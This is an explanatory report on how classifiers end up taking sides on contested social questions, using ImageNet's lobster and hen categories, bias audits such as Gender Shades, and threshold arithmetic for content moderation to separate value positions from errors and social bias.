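# The values expressed by classifiers: studying a model's decisions on contested social questions

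## How a classifier comes to decide a contested question

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of a set of categories. The input may be a photograph, a social media post or a grant application, and its category, or label, may be "golden retriever", "spam" or "hate speech". Instead of writing out rules, programmers usually fit a model to examples that people have already labeled or, more recently, describe the categories in words to a general language model. People would agree on the label for most inputs, but for moral or social reasons they disagree about what belongs in some categories. A classifier has to label every input, including the disputed ones.

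"Lobster" is a small example. The word could apply to a live animal on the sea floor, a freshly boiled one or a plated tail with butter, which do not look much alike. Dictionary.com's entry for *lobster* lists the meat as a sense of the word, and says the live animal is usually dull green and its shell turns bright red in cooking. A person sorting photographs of the three could ask what the sorting was for, while an image classifier just returns a label for each.

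### From photograph to label

The input to an image classifier is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers ("weights"), turns this grid into one raw score for every category. The softmax function then converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. If z_k is the raw score of category k, and there are n categories, the probability of k is

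p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n))

and the label is the category with the largest probability.

To illustrate this rule with made-up numbers, suppose the plated lobster gets raw scores of 4.0 for "plate", 3.5 for "American lobster" and 2.0 for "restaurant", and that all the other categories together add 5 to the denominator. The probabilities are then about 55% for plate, 33% for lobster and 7% for restaurant, so the label is "plate". If "plate" were removed from the list of categories and the network left unchanged, "American lobster" would win with 73%. A classifier of this kind cannot answer "both" or "neither", so its decision on a lobster depends partly on which rival categories its designers included.

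Researchers can also regroup the categories afterwards. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), which scores 40 image classifiers, adds up the probabilities of all the categories that belong to one object, then picks the object with the largest total. The same step would merge "American lobster" with "spiny lobster".

The weights come from training. Somebody has labelled each training photograph, and the training procedure treats that label, called the ground truth, as correct. The procedure computes a penalty, most often −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the ground-truth label. For the plated lobster above, the penalty is 1.11 if the ground truth is "American lobster" and 0.61 if it is "plate". The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection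 many times. The arithmetic is the same for both labels, so the label somebody chose determines whether the network shifts towards "American lobster" or "plate" for photographs of this sort.

### ImageNet

For image classifiers, the best-known source of such labels is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dates from 2009. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) counts five official versions and at least four unofficial ones, and the 2011 release alone has 21,841 categories and about 14 million images. Most people use the name for a subset made for a yearly competition, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) carefully distinguishes from the larger collection. The subset has 1,000 categories and, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing.

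*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the ImageNet dataset was built. Its categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, each with a short definition. The team searched for each category's synonyms on image search engines, in English and in translation into languages such as Chinese and Spanish. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw the candidate images beside the definition and a Wikipedia link, and marked whether each image contained the thing defined. Because workers sometimes disagreed, several voted on each image, and the team included it only if a convincing majority said yes. In each category, at least ten people voted on a first sample, and the team used those votes to decide how much agreement to require for the rest. Each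 photograph ended up with a single ground-truth label.

In the lobster example, ImageNet has no plain "lobster" label. The nearest is "American lobster, Northern lobster, Maine lobster, Homarus americanus", followed by one for spiny lobster. There is no label for cooked lobster, although cheeseburger, carbonara and meat loaf each have one. Open English Wordnet, which continues the original dictionary, has two entries for American lobster, one for the flesh and one for the animal. ImageNet's label matches the animal entry word for word, including the Latin name, so by its label the category is an animal.

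In practice the label is less clear, because three of its four names also refer to the meat, and a web search for "Maine lobster" can plausibly return dinners as well as animals. A worker shown a red lobster on a platter had to decide whether it was a "lobster of Atlantic coast of America", which is the dictionary's whole definition and doesn't specify whether the lobster is alive. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that workers could only confirm or reject the suggested label and saw no alternatives. If a majority voted yes, the image was labelled "lobster" for training, even though no one had considered whether "plate" fit better.

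The supply of photographs matters as well as the votes. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick had specialists review the validation images of wild animals. Across five fish categories, including sturgeon and coho salmon, 61.6% of the images had people in them, and far more showed anglers holding up a catch than fish in water. Those photographs are correctly labeled, but they overwhelmingly show fish as something to catch.

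Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, is the share of test photographs on which its label matches the ground truth. The 40 classifiers in *A Hard Background Pairing* range from 63.1% to 88.9% on ImageNet's validation images. Early systems did far worse, and the ImageNet competition let them submit several guesses per photograph and scored the best match. A University of Tokyo results page shows a photograph with the ground truth "American lobster" for which the system's top guess was "pajama". Its second guess was the lobster, so the answer counted as correct.

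### Where the line falls

The decision boundary is the line between the inputs that a classifier puts in a category and those that it leaves out. For an image classifier, it runs through the images on which the category ties with its strongest rival. In a series of photographs that starts with a lobster on the sea bed and ends with a heap of white meat on a plate, the label changes at some frame. Nobody chose that frame. Its position depends on the weights, and so on the training photographs and the list of categories. Researchers sometimes deliberately look for images near the boundary. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026), for instance, tests eight ImageNet classifiers on pictures that could pass for a duck or a rabbit.

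Even an expert cannot always say where the line should be. One of the specialists who worked for Luccioni and Rolnick had trouble with the label "cricket". Katydids are close relatives of crickets, and in Britain people call them bush-crickets. The specialist would not count a katydid as a cricket, but conceded that a classifier that did so was not necessarily wrong, since the answer depends on "where the classification boundary is set".

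### Classifiers for text

A trained text classifier splits text into words or fragments of words and turns these into numbers, from which a network computes a raw score z. When the only possible answers are yes and no, the formula p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts z into the probability of a yes. The operator chooses the threshold above which that probability counts as a yes.

Suppose a wildlife forum uses a classifier to tag posts about lobsters. A diver describes one under a ledge, a cook asks how long to boil a two-pounder, and a diner praises a lobster roll. The classifier scores the three posts 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the diver's and cook's posts get the tag. At 0.8 only the diver's does, and at 0.3 all three do, with no change to the model. Which posts count as being about lobsters therefore depends on whoever labelled the training posts and whoever set the threshold,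 who may have considered only how many posts the moderators can read in a day.

People who label text (annotators) often disagree in ways that more careful labeling would not resolve. A standard example is whether a chatbot's reply is safe. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses such data and groups the labels by the values behind them.

A prompted classifier needs no labelled examples for the task. The user gives a general language model an instruction, such as "Answer yes or no: is this post about lobsters?", along with the post. The model computes a probability for every word fragment that could come next and produces its answer from those probabilities. Many current systems write out some reasoning before they answer. The relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" also provide a score, but the user normally sees only the word.

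The instruction's wording now largely defines the category, and it may leave much unspecified. Open English Wordnet lists two senses of "lobster", the "flesh of a lobster" and the animal, and it describes even the animal as one of several "edible marine crustaceans". If an instruction says only "lobster", the model chooses between these senses based on what it learned from its training text. Kisel and colleagues describe the same problem for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written category names. ImageNet has separate categories for crane the bird and crane the machine, and the bare name cannot distinguish them. The researchers also ran OpenCLIP, an open-source relative, on the training photographs that ImageNet labels "tiger cat". It labelled 57.2% of them "tabby", 23.8% "tiger" and only 6.9% "tiger cat". Part of this mismatch comes from the dataset, whose "tiger cat" category includes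 many actual tigers.

A more careful instruction ("count cooked lobster too") specifies how to classify the platter. Its author has then decided the contested question, which is probably better than leaving it to the model, but the classification still reflects one answer to that question.

### Contested questions and value positions

In this report, a contested question is a question of social importance on which informed people disagree and which no accepted procedure settles. So not every unclear boundary between categories is worth studying as a matter of values. Whether a katydid is a cricket matters very little in public life, and a zoologist can settle whether an animal is an American lobster or a spiny lobster by looking at its claws.

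The platter is a better candidate, if a modest one. New York's city council is considering a bill that would ban restaurants from boiling lobsters and other crustaceans alive. Species Unite's *No Animal Deserves to Be Boiled Alive*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, says it would not stop anyone eating crustaceans and lists Austria, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland among the countries that already have bans. Eastman (2026), in *NYC Council Considers Live-Lobster Boiling Ban, Leaving Restaurateurs Steaming*, reports that the sponsors cite research on crustacean pain and that restaurateurs object. Much of the quarrel is about whether a lobster in a kitchen is a creature or an ingredient. Although the bill does not concern labels, anyone who sorts photographs of lobsters into animals and dishes touches on the same question.

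The idea of studying classifiers this way comes from Penman, Babu and Raghunathan (2024). *What Values Do ImageNet-trained Classifiers Enact?* defines a classifier's values as those of its actions that "speak to open questions of significant social concern", such as what counts as nutritious or what it means to be modest. It reports at least seven such values in classifiers trained on ImageNet. The definition concerns what a classifier does with its inputs, and doesn't require the model or the people who built it to have any beliefs or intentions.

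A value position is then a regular pattern in a classifier's decisions that amounts to taking one side of a contested question. The pattern has to be regular because a single platter labelled "plate" could be the result of an odd camera angle. If a classifier accepts 96 of 100 live lobsters as "lobster", 90 of 100 boiled ones and 15 of 100 plated dishes, the counts show roughly where the boundary runs, but not which side the classifier has taken. One reader might think it reserves the word for the whole animal, and approve on the animal's behalf. Another might think it ignores the animal once it is served as food, which is roughly what the campaigners complain of. Getting from the counts to a position takes an argument about what the categories mean to people, and that argument can be wrong even when the counts are right.

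### Outside the laboratory

Mislabelling a lobster does little harm, but platforms also use classifiers to decide which posts to remove as hate speech, and officials in the United States have used a chatbot to pick out humanities grants related to "diversity". Luccioni and Rolnick note that people use ImageNet for sorting photographs and for image search, where it can influence which animals the public sees and learns about. Developers also adapt models trained on ImageNet to other tasks with new categories. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Luccioni warns that associations from the original training can persist in the adapted models, and gives predictive policing as a worrying example.

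A deployed classifier applies the same boundary to every input, possibly millions a day, whereas human clerks can ask a colleague about a doubtful case and will sometimes decide the same case differently. Someone whose post is removed or whose application is rejected usually learns the outcome but not the score, the threshold or the wording of the prompt.

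## Telling a value position from a social bias and from an error

Most research on troubling decisions by classifiers has looked for social bias, a pattern of decisions that treats social groups unequally in a way people consider wrong. The study of value positions grew out of that research and uses many of its methods, but doesn't share all of its assumptions.

### What the bias studies found

The best-known bias study, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces by gender from photographs. Two existing collections of test faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one, 86.2% in the other), so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's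 skin on a standard six-point scale. The products classified between 87.9% and 93.7% of all the faces correctly. But each did worst on darker-skinned women, misclassifying between 20.8% and 34.7% of them, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa to check whether poor photographs explained the gap, since the African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. South Africa's parliament had sharp, consistent portraits and members with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and none of the other members.

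In *Excavating AI* (2019), Crawford and Paglen examined ImageNet's labels. The full collection had 2,833 categories of person, among them "failure", "bad person" and many racist and misogynistic terms. One photograph of a young woman lying on a beach towel had the label "kleptomaniac". Researchers had rarely discussed these categories, which were not part of the competition subset. Crawford and Paglen trained a classifier on them and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph of themselves and see the label it assigned. According to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), the ImageNet team had already begun its own review in the autumn of 2018, with graduate students sorting the categories into "safe" and "unsafe".

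Removing bad labels does not remove every problem, because a model can pick up associations from pictures alone. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, examined two models, iGPT and SimCLRv2, that had learned from ImageNet's photographs without seeing any labels. Such a model turns each image into a long list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists gives a measure of how alike the model treats the images. For an image w, a set A of pleasant images and a set B of unpleasant ones, Steed and Caliskan computed

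s(w) = (average similarity of w to A) − (average similarity of w to B)

They then averaged s over each of two groups of images, such as flowers and insects, subtracted the second average from the first, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of s over both groups together. The result, called the effect size, is positive if the flowers are closer to the pleasant images than the insects are.

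The method adapts a psychological test that times people as they pair concepts. At least one of the two models reproduced 8 of the 15 human associations tested. The association of flowers with pleasantness had an effect size of 1.69 in SimCLRv2 and 0.34 in iGPT. Men were associated with careers and women with family (0.74 and 0.62), and Black faces were closer to weapons and white faces to tools. Some samples were tiny, with only six faces per group in the weapons test, and a direct test of race against pleasantness found no significant effect. The study is therefore stronger evidence that such models absorb some human associations than that they absorb any particular one.

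One later audit, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), tested 14 CLIP-style models on portraits of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts, with eight labels to choose from, including "human being", "animal", "thief" and "criminal". For the larger models, expanding the training collection from 400 million to 2 billion samples raised the probability of "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. For the smaller models, the same expansion lowered it by 20% and 47% respectively, so more data did not reliably reduce the bias.

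### What a bias study presupposes

All of these studies rely on an answer that few people would dispute. Buolamwini and Gebru determined each politician's gender from name, title and appearance, and counted a product as wrong if it returned the other label. In the audit by Birhane and colleagues, the right answer is "human being" because nobody can tell from a neutral portrait that its subject is a criminal. Crawford and Paglen needed readers to agree only that "kleptomaniac" was a wrong label for the woman on the towel.

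Steed and Caliskan's calculation shows how much this agreement matters. They use the same formula to calculate an effect size for flowers and insects and another for men, women and careers. In SimCLRv2, the flower effect is more than twice as large, yet they call the flower association innocuous and the gender one potentially harmful. That judgement rests on what people know about the treatment of women and can't be derived from an effect size.

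There is no such agreement about value positions. Penman and colleagues describe their work as building on studies of social bias, but add that a classifier's values are "not necessarily morally loathsome". Many people may be happy with a classifier's position. For example, a classifier that regularly reserves "lobster" for the animal expresses a value position, but not an objectionable one.

An error, a bias and a value position each call for a different question:

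| Pattern | Question to ask | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error | Would informed people who looked at the input and understood the category agree that the label is wrong? | A hammer gets the label "shovel" |
| Social bias | Does the classifier treat social groups unequally, in a way people hold to be wrong? | A product misclassifies darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men |
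| Value position | Would informed people disagree about the label for moral or social reasons, and does the classifier regularly come down on one side? | A classifier regularly leaves cooked lobsters out of "lobster" |

The phrase "for moral or social reasons" excludes cases that are merely ambiguous, such as the duck-rabbit pictures in *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*.

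A single system can fit more than one row. The gap that Buolamwini and Gebru measured is a social bias. But all three products had only two labels, female and male, and the companies' documentation left unclear whether these referred to biological sex or gender identity. People disagree about whether everyone belongs in one of two categories, and about whether a face shows which. Labeling every face "female" or "male" in effect assumes that the answer to both questions is yes. Making a product's error rates equal for all groups would remove the bias but not this value position.

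Crawford and Paglen recount that IBM, after criticism of its software's performance on darker-skinned faces, assembled almost a million photographs to balance skin tone, facial structure, age and gender. The new dataset still labeled gender only as male or female. Crawford and Paglen object to this, but other people would defend it, so it is better described as a position than a defect. Even Buolamwini and Gebru, who call the two-way scheme reductionist, had to use it to score the products.

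The answers to the test questions can also change over time. Crawford and Paglen write that the Library of Congress filed books on gay and lesbian themes under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes" until a campaign by librarians persuaded it to stop in 1972. Presumably many cataloguers had thought the heading was a plain description. During the campaign it represented one side of a dispute, and today most readers would call it a bias. So a researcher who reports a value position should say who disagrees about it, where and when.

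Crawford and Paglen would probably find the table too tidy. They argue that training data has no "neutral" vantage point, and that collecting and labelling images is always a form of politics. Somebody did choose every category, but that doesn't mean every label is in dispute. People of any politics would agree that a hammer is not a shovel. If researchers couldn't call that label an error, they couldn't tell a classifier that takes sides from one that doesn't work.

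### Dough, bagels and apparent mistakes

Informed people have to look at the input to find out whether a label is an error. The usual accuracy figures don't include this step, and adding it can change them a lot. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), one classifier's error rate on ImageNet drops from 22.69% to 9.47% if a label also counts as correct when at least four out of five people agree with it.

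In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed a later classifier's apparent mistakes one by one. They started from 20,000 validation images for which earlier reviewers had listed every label they considered acceptable. The classifier's label was not on the list for 676 of these images. The title refers to one of them, an unbaked bagel that the classifier labeled "bagel" when the ground-truth label was "dough".

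A panel of five reviewers concluded that in 298 of the 676 cases (44%) the classifier was right, the answer was unclear, or the ground truth was faulty. They rated 155 of the remaining 378, or 23% of all the cases, as "major" mistakes, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong, such as pieces of dough labelled "jigsaw puzzle". The panel rated the rest as minor, and thought that even trained reviewers might argue over some of them.

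In many of the other 77% of cases, the photograph showed two things, such as a tape player and a cassette, and the list had only one of them, so the 77% cannot all be counted as disputes about a boundary. In another case, the ground truth label was "bee", but the insect was a bee-fly. The classifier also confused two dog breeds, the kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees, which a breeder could tell apart. The panel had no separate category of mistake for cases like the bagel, where everybody knows what is in the picture and the only question is what to call it. The bagel is also not a contested question in this report's sense, because nothing of social importance depends on it. So the review is a good reason to be suspicious of the word "error", but it cannot be used to count the value positions a classifier takes.

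The panel could settle some doubtful cases with outside evidence. The classifier had labelled one yellow car a taxi, though nothing but its colour marked it as one. The reviewers recognized a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, and found pictures of that city's taxis with the same model of car and the same style of licence plate, which showed that the classifier was right. Evidence of this kind could not settle the question of the bagel.

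The panel relied heavily on the other validation images with the same label to decide the borders of categories, even where these images clashed with the reviewers' own definitions. This is a sensible way to keep personal opinions out, but it makes earlier labelling decisions the standard of correctness. If earlier workers had accepted only baked bagels, labelling an unbaked one as a bagel would count as a mistake. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements reflect the worldview of five people. Peychev, Müller and colleagues add that such manual review takes a lot of time and is prone to inconsistency, so a different panel might well have arrived at a figure other than 44%.

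### Why an accurate classifier still takes a position

The argument from inductive risk, from the philosophy of science, is a reason to think that value positions won't disappear as a classifier's accuracy improves.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists make value judgements in their ordinary work, whether or not they want to, because that work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxin, for example, should demand more evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

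The argument goes against a hope that Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, traces to the 1930s and 1940s. Philosophers then accepted that culture and personality affect how scientists come up with ideas, but wanted scientists to justify those ideas by reason and evidence alone. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, finds a similar hope in computing, where people accept that values enter through the data and through what users do with the output, but assume that the steps in between are neutral. Johnson replies that a program's inferences also go beyond its evidence and so carry inductive risk of their own. Johnson's main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and Johnson reads the disputes over its fairness as new versions of the old argument about values in science. If that is right, people in these disputes also disagree about where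 to draw the line between a social bias and a value position, because they disagree about which inequalities are wrong.

For a yes-or-no classifier, simple arithmetic makes the argument precise. Consider a moderation system, a classifier that helps decide which posts break a service's rules. Let p be the probability that a post is hate speech. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrong flag, which removes an acceptable post, and C_FN the cost of a wrong pass, which leaves a hateful one up. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. A flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. A pass is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

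(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the service should flag the post when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Suppose one service considers a hateful post that slips through four times as bad as a wrongly removed one. It assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong removal and 4 to a missed hateful post, so its threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. Another service worries more about silencing people, reverses the two losses, and gets a threshold of 0.8. For a post with a score of 0.5, the first service has an expected loss of 0.5 if it removes the post and 2 if it keeps it, so it removes the post. The second has an expected loss of 2 for removing and 0.5 for keeping, so it keeps the post. The services may use the same classifier, and neither has made a mistake in its reasoning. Both keep posts that score below 0.2 and remove those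 above 0.8, so their difference in values affects only the posts in between.

Leaving the threshold at 0.5 is still a choice, because 0.5 is correct only if both mistakes are equally bad. Returning an image classifier's most probable category relies on a similar assumption, that every wrong label is equally bad. That may be fine for dog breeds, but it is harder to defend for the portraits that Birhane and colleagues used, where "criminal" is surely a worse mistake than most. Users often can't change the assumption. Buolamwini and Gebru note that the companies they tested had chosen the thresholds themselves and gave customers no way to adjust them.

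One reply to Rudner is that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's original argument, but rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments, starting from a more general assumption about the form in which they must communicate their results. The reply has some merit for classifiers, because a developer who publishes scores lets the operator, who may understand the setting better, weigh the consequences, though the operator must still either remove a post or keep it.

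The score isn't neutral either. In practice, "the probability that this post is hate speech" means something like the probability that the people who labelled the training posts would call it hate speech. If those annotators consistently labelled jokes about a religion as hate speech, a new joke of that kind might score 0.99, and both services would remove it. Rudner's argument is about decisions made in doubt, so it doesn't cover this case, where there is hardly any. A classifier that matched the annotators' labels every time would leave no risk of error to weigh, but it would still classify those jokes as hate speech. Value judgements can therefore enter both through decisions about how bad each kind of mistake is and through the definition of the category, and better accuracy helps only with the first.

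### Two objections

Some readers will object that classifiers don't have values and only the people who make them do. Valuing something usually means caring about it, and perhaps being able to give reasons for it, and a classifier does neither because it only does arithmetic. Talk of "the classifier's values" can also make the company that sells it seem not to be responsible for what it does.

The definition that Penman and colleagues use doesn't require a model to care about anything, so it avoids the first part of this objection. Attributing every position to the model's makers would also often be wrong. For instance, nobody decided where ImageNet's "lobster" category should end. The engineers behind iGPT and SimCLRv2 presumably never chose to link women with family, and someone had to test the models to discover that link, because interviewing the engineers would not have revealed it.

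People who build models have values that affect their work. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) argue that when researchers judge models mainly by accuracy, with plenty of data and computing power available, they favour the centralization of power and disfavour privacy and environmental sustainability. But these are values of a research field, and knowing them doesn't let us predict how a particular classifier will classify a platter of lobster.

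The objection is still right about responsibility. A classifier can't be held responsible for a pattern in its decisions, so the developers who trained it and the operators who set its threshold are responsible, even for results they did not intend. Describing the pattern as a value position does not excuse them.

The second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that an apparent position is often just poor performance on unfamiliar inputs. In an example from the bagel review, a classifier mistook a hammer standing upright outdoors for a shovel. The ten most similar photographs that the reviewers could find all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation images was outdoors. If a classifier had instead labeled a regional dish served on a banana leaf as a plant, a researcher might easily have seen a position on whose cooking counts as food, when the leaf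 had caused the error.

Researchers therefore have to test this explanation before they claim that a classifier expresses a position. One way is to compare inputs that are equally unfamiliar to it, much as Buolamwini and Gebru used the South African portraits to test the effect of picture quality. Scarce training data will explain some apparent positions but is unlikely to explain all of them, because Penman and colleagues found that performance did not straightforwardly follow each subgroup's share of the training set.

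Unfamiliarity and a value position can also occur together. The classifier's training data may contain few photographs of meals on banana leaves because the people who collected them, or the search engines they used, did not treat such meals as typical food. In that case, the classifier acquired the position through the gap in its data, and a cook whose dish is missing from a search for "food" is affected in the same way whatever the cause.

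## The ImageNet study: seven values in ordinary object categories

Penman and colleagues introduced the idea of a classifier's values in a paper that is also the most extensive attempt to find them. They examined ImageNet's training and validation photographs, then used their own photographs to test classifiers trained on ImageNet. They identified 118 categories whose boundaries bear on an open social question, and concluded that the classifiers enact at least seven values, including ones about nutrition and modesty.

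The paper was submitted to the 2020 edition of FAT, a conference on fairness in computing now called FAccT, but was posted online only in February 2024. It is listed there as submitted, not accepted. Its classifiers therefore date from the 2010s, and nobody appears to have replicated the study or repeated its tests on newer models, so it is best read as a demonstration of a method.

### Reading the photographs

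The method starts with looking at the photographs to see which versions of a thing a category includes and which it leaves out. People who use ImageNet only to compare accuracy scores don't need to look at them. Penman and colleagues picked out 118 categories, about 12% of the thousand in the competition subset.

The wildlife review by Luccioni and Rolnick shows what such reading can find, although they were looking for mistakes and biases. Some photographs of the hartebeest, an African antelope, show a dead animal beside the people who shot it. Hunters and their opponents disagree about whether an antelope is a proper trophy, so these photographs touch on a contested question. Many of the jellyfish seem to be in aquariums, which might raise a milder question about captivity. Another category, "tusker", covers elephants with long tusks. It overlaps with "African elephant" and groups the animals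 by a feature that interests laypeople more than zoologists.

Other oddities are plain errors. Of the 50 validation images for the black-footed ferret, an endangered species, only two show one. Almost all the others show domestic ferrets inside houses, probably because image searches return mostly pet ferrets. Nobody has a moral or social reason to call a pet ferret a black-footed ferret, so this category is not evidence of a value position.

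Reviewing images on this scale is expensive. Luccioni and Rolnick hired 20 specialists to check 13,450 images, for a total of nearly $10,000. At the same rate per image, checking all 1.28 million training photographs would cost roughly $950,000. Anyone who repeats the work will probably have to look at only a sample, and may miss versions of a thing that are rare in the collection.

### Testing a boundary

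Examining the photographs shows only what a classifier learned from, so Penman and colleagues used rival test sets to find out what it does. These are two sets of images for the same category, each representing one answer to the open question. ImageNet's validation images would often be too few for this. If 45 of a category's 50 images show one version of the category and five show the other, a single photograph changes the success rate on the second version by 20 percentage points.

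The category "hen", listed in Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k*, can illustrate the procedure. The example and its numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher reviews the training photographs and finds that nearly all of them show living birds. "Hen" can also mean a bird prepared as food, and people disagree about whether they should eat hens. So the researcher collects 100 photographs of live hens and 100 of whole plucked or roasted hens, and runs both sets through a classifier. The classifier labels 92 of the live hens "hen" and 11 of the plucked or roasted ones, a gap of 81 percentage points.

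The next step is to check which labels the classifier gave the other 89 birds. ImageNet has no category for roast chicken, so if most of the 89 were labelled "plate" or "meat loaf", the classifier in effect treated them as food rather than as animals. If the labels are scattered among "pillow", "conch" and "baseball", the classifier didn't recognize the birds, and the researcher has little to interpret. Even the label "plate" doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier ruled out "hen", since the photograph may show both a hen and a plate.

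If the pattern holds up, the researcher might conclude that the classifier treats a hen as a living creature until it becomes food. That conclusion concerns a contested question and goes some way beyond what the figures 92 and 11 show.

The link between label and value is less direct for modesty, because ImageNet has no category called "modest". But it has categories for clothes, including "abaya" (a loose robe that many Muslim women wear), "bikini" and "miniskirt". A researcher could compare closed black abayas worn with a headscarf against open, brightly coloured ones worn over jeans. Suppose the classifier labelled the first set "abaya" and the second "cloak" or "kimono". Its labels would match the view that only the stricter style is really an abaya. But a shop might sell both garments as abayas, and its staff would call the second set of labels a mistake. To present the result as a position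 on modesty, the researcher has to show that people who disagree about the garment do so because they disagree about modesty.

### How context changes the value

The value expressed by a classifier's decisions can also depend on the setting. Penman and colleagues describe what they call a rhetorical method for working out how. Rhetoric is the study of how language affects an audience in a particular situation, and a classifier's label is language that someone receives in a particular setting.

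In a photo app, the invented hen classifier would keep roast dinners out of the album called "hens", and someone who keeps hens as pets would probably be glad. In an app that logs meals, the same 89 decisions would stop chicken dinners from being logged as chicken, and most users would report that as a bug. The classifier would have the same success rates in both apps, even though its decisions would answer a different question in each.

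Researchers therefore can't identify a classifier's value position from its weights alone. A claim that a classifier "values" living hens is shorthand for a claim about its decisions in some setting, and a careful researcher names the setting. The count of seven also depends on the contexts used. Penman and colleagues write "at least", and a different set of contexts could well produce a longer list. Seven out of 118 isn't a success rate either, because the 118 are categories and one value may involve several of them.

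### The effect of training proportions

In the study, a classifier's performance on each version of a thing did not simply follow how common that version was in its training photographs. Rival test sets were therefore needed, because counting the training photographs was not enough to predict performance.

A full ImageNet training category contains 1,300 photographs, according to *A graphical method of cumulative differences between two subpopulations* (2021). If 1,170 of the hen photographs showed live birds and 130 showed roast ones, the ratio would be nine to one. Roast chickens look much alike, so 130 examples might be plenty, whereas live hens vary in colour and pose. The classifier also has to distinguish live hens from the closely related category "cock", and roast ones from "plate". Depending on how these factors combine, it could do better or worse on roast birds than the ratio suggests.

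The finding affects how we should read other studies of datasets. Luccioni and Rolnick report that 62% of the "jay" images show the blue jay, one of the world's 49 jay species, and suggest that a model trained on the category may do poorly on the other 48. This worry is reasonable, especially since many of those species look very different. But their evidence is about the photographs, and only testing a classifier could show how large the effect is or which species it affects.

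Some later evidence from whole datasets supports the same conclusion. *X-Factor* (2025) describes an experiment in which a wide range of models were trained on thousands of datasets, each controlled for size and for the balance between categories. It starts from the premise that a model's design, the size of its dataset and the balance between categories all influence performance but don't fully account for it. Its title gives the proposed explanation, that quality is a property of the dataset itself. The support is only indirect, because the experiment deals with the balance between categories, while Penman and colleagues deal with subgroups inside a category.

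"Not straightforwardly" is also compatible with a loose relationship. Common versions may well do better on average, but with enough exceptions that the counts don't reliably predict a particular case. Finding out what else produced a position requires separate investigation.

### Agreement between classifiers

The study's conclusion is about ImageNet-trained classifiers in general, which makes sense only if different classifiers draw similar boundaries. Research on ImageNet's ordinary validation images suggests that they do. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) compares models with different designs and training methods. According to figures quoted in a blog post about the paper, all the models get the same 48.2% of the images right and the same 14.3% wrong, so they differ only on the remaining 37.5%. A shorter paper on the same phenomenon, *ImageNet Suffers from Dichotomous Data Difficulty*,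 concludes that models end up with a similar decision boundary whatever their design or training objective.

*ImageNet-X* examines the mistakes of many more models, 2,200 in all. It uses human annotations of each validation image for sixteen factors, such as pose, background and lighting. The models failed in consistent ways across these factors, whatever their design and training.

If five classifiers all leave out roast hens, the result probably isn't a quirk of one network or training run, and a company that dislikes it is unlikely to avoid it by switching to another classifier trained on the same photographs. But the five results are not independent evidence that the classifiers have taken a position on food, because the classifiers share a training set and would also share any confusion it causes.

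Agreement between models is more informative for some categories than for others. In *Trivial or impossible*, 60% of the bird images are classified correctly by every model, and fewer than 5% are misclassified by every model. For implements, containers and miscellaneous objects, the figures are 20% and 10%. A set of hens that every classifier missed would therefore be unusual and worth a closer look. The models disagree much more often on tools, so a researcher who tested only one or two of them could easily mistake one model's quirk for a position that models generally share.

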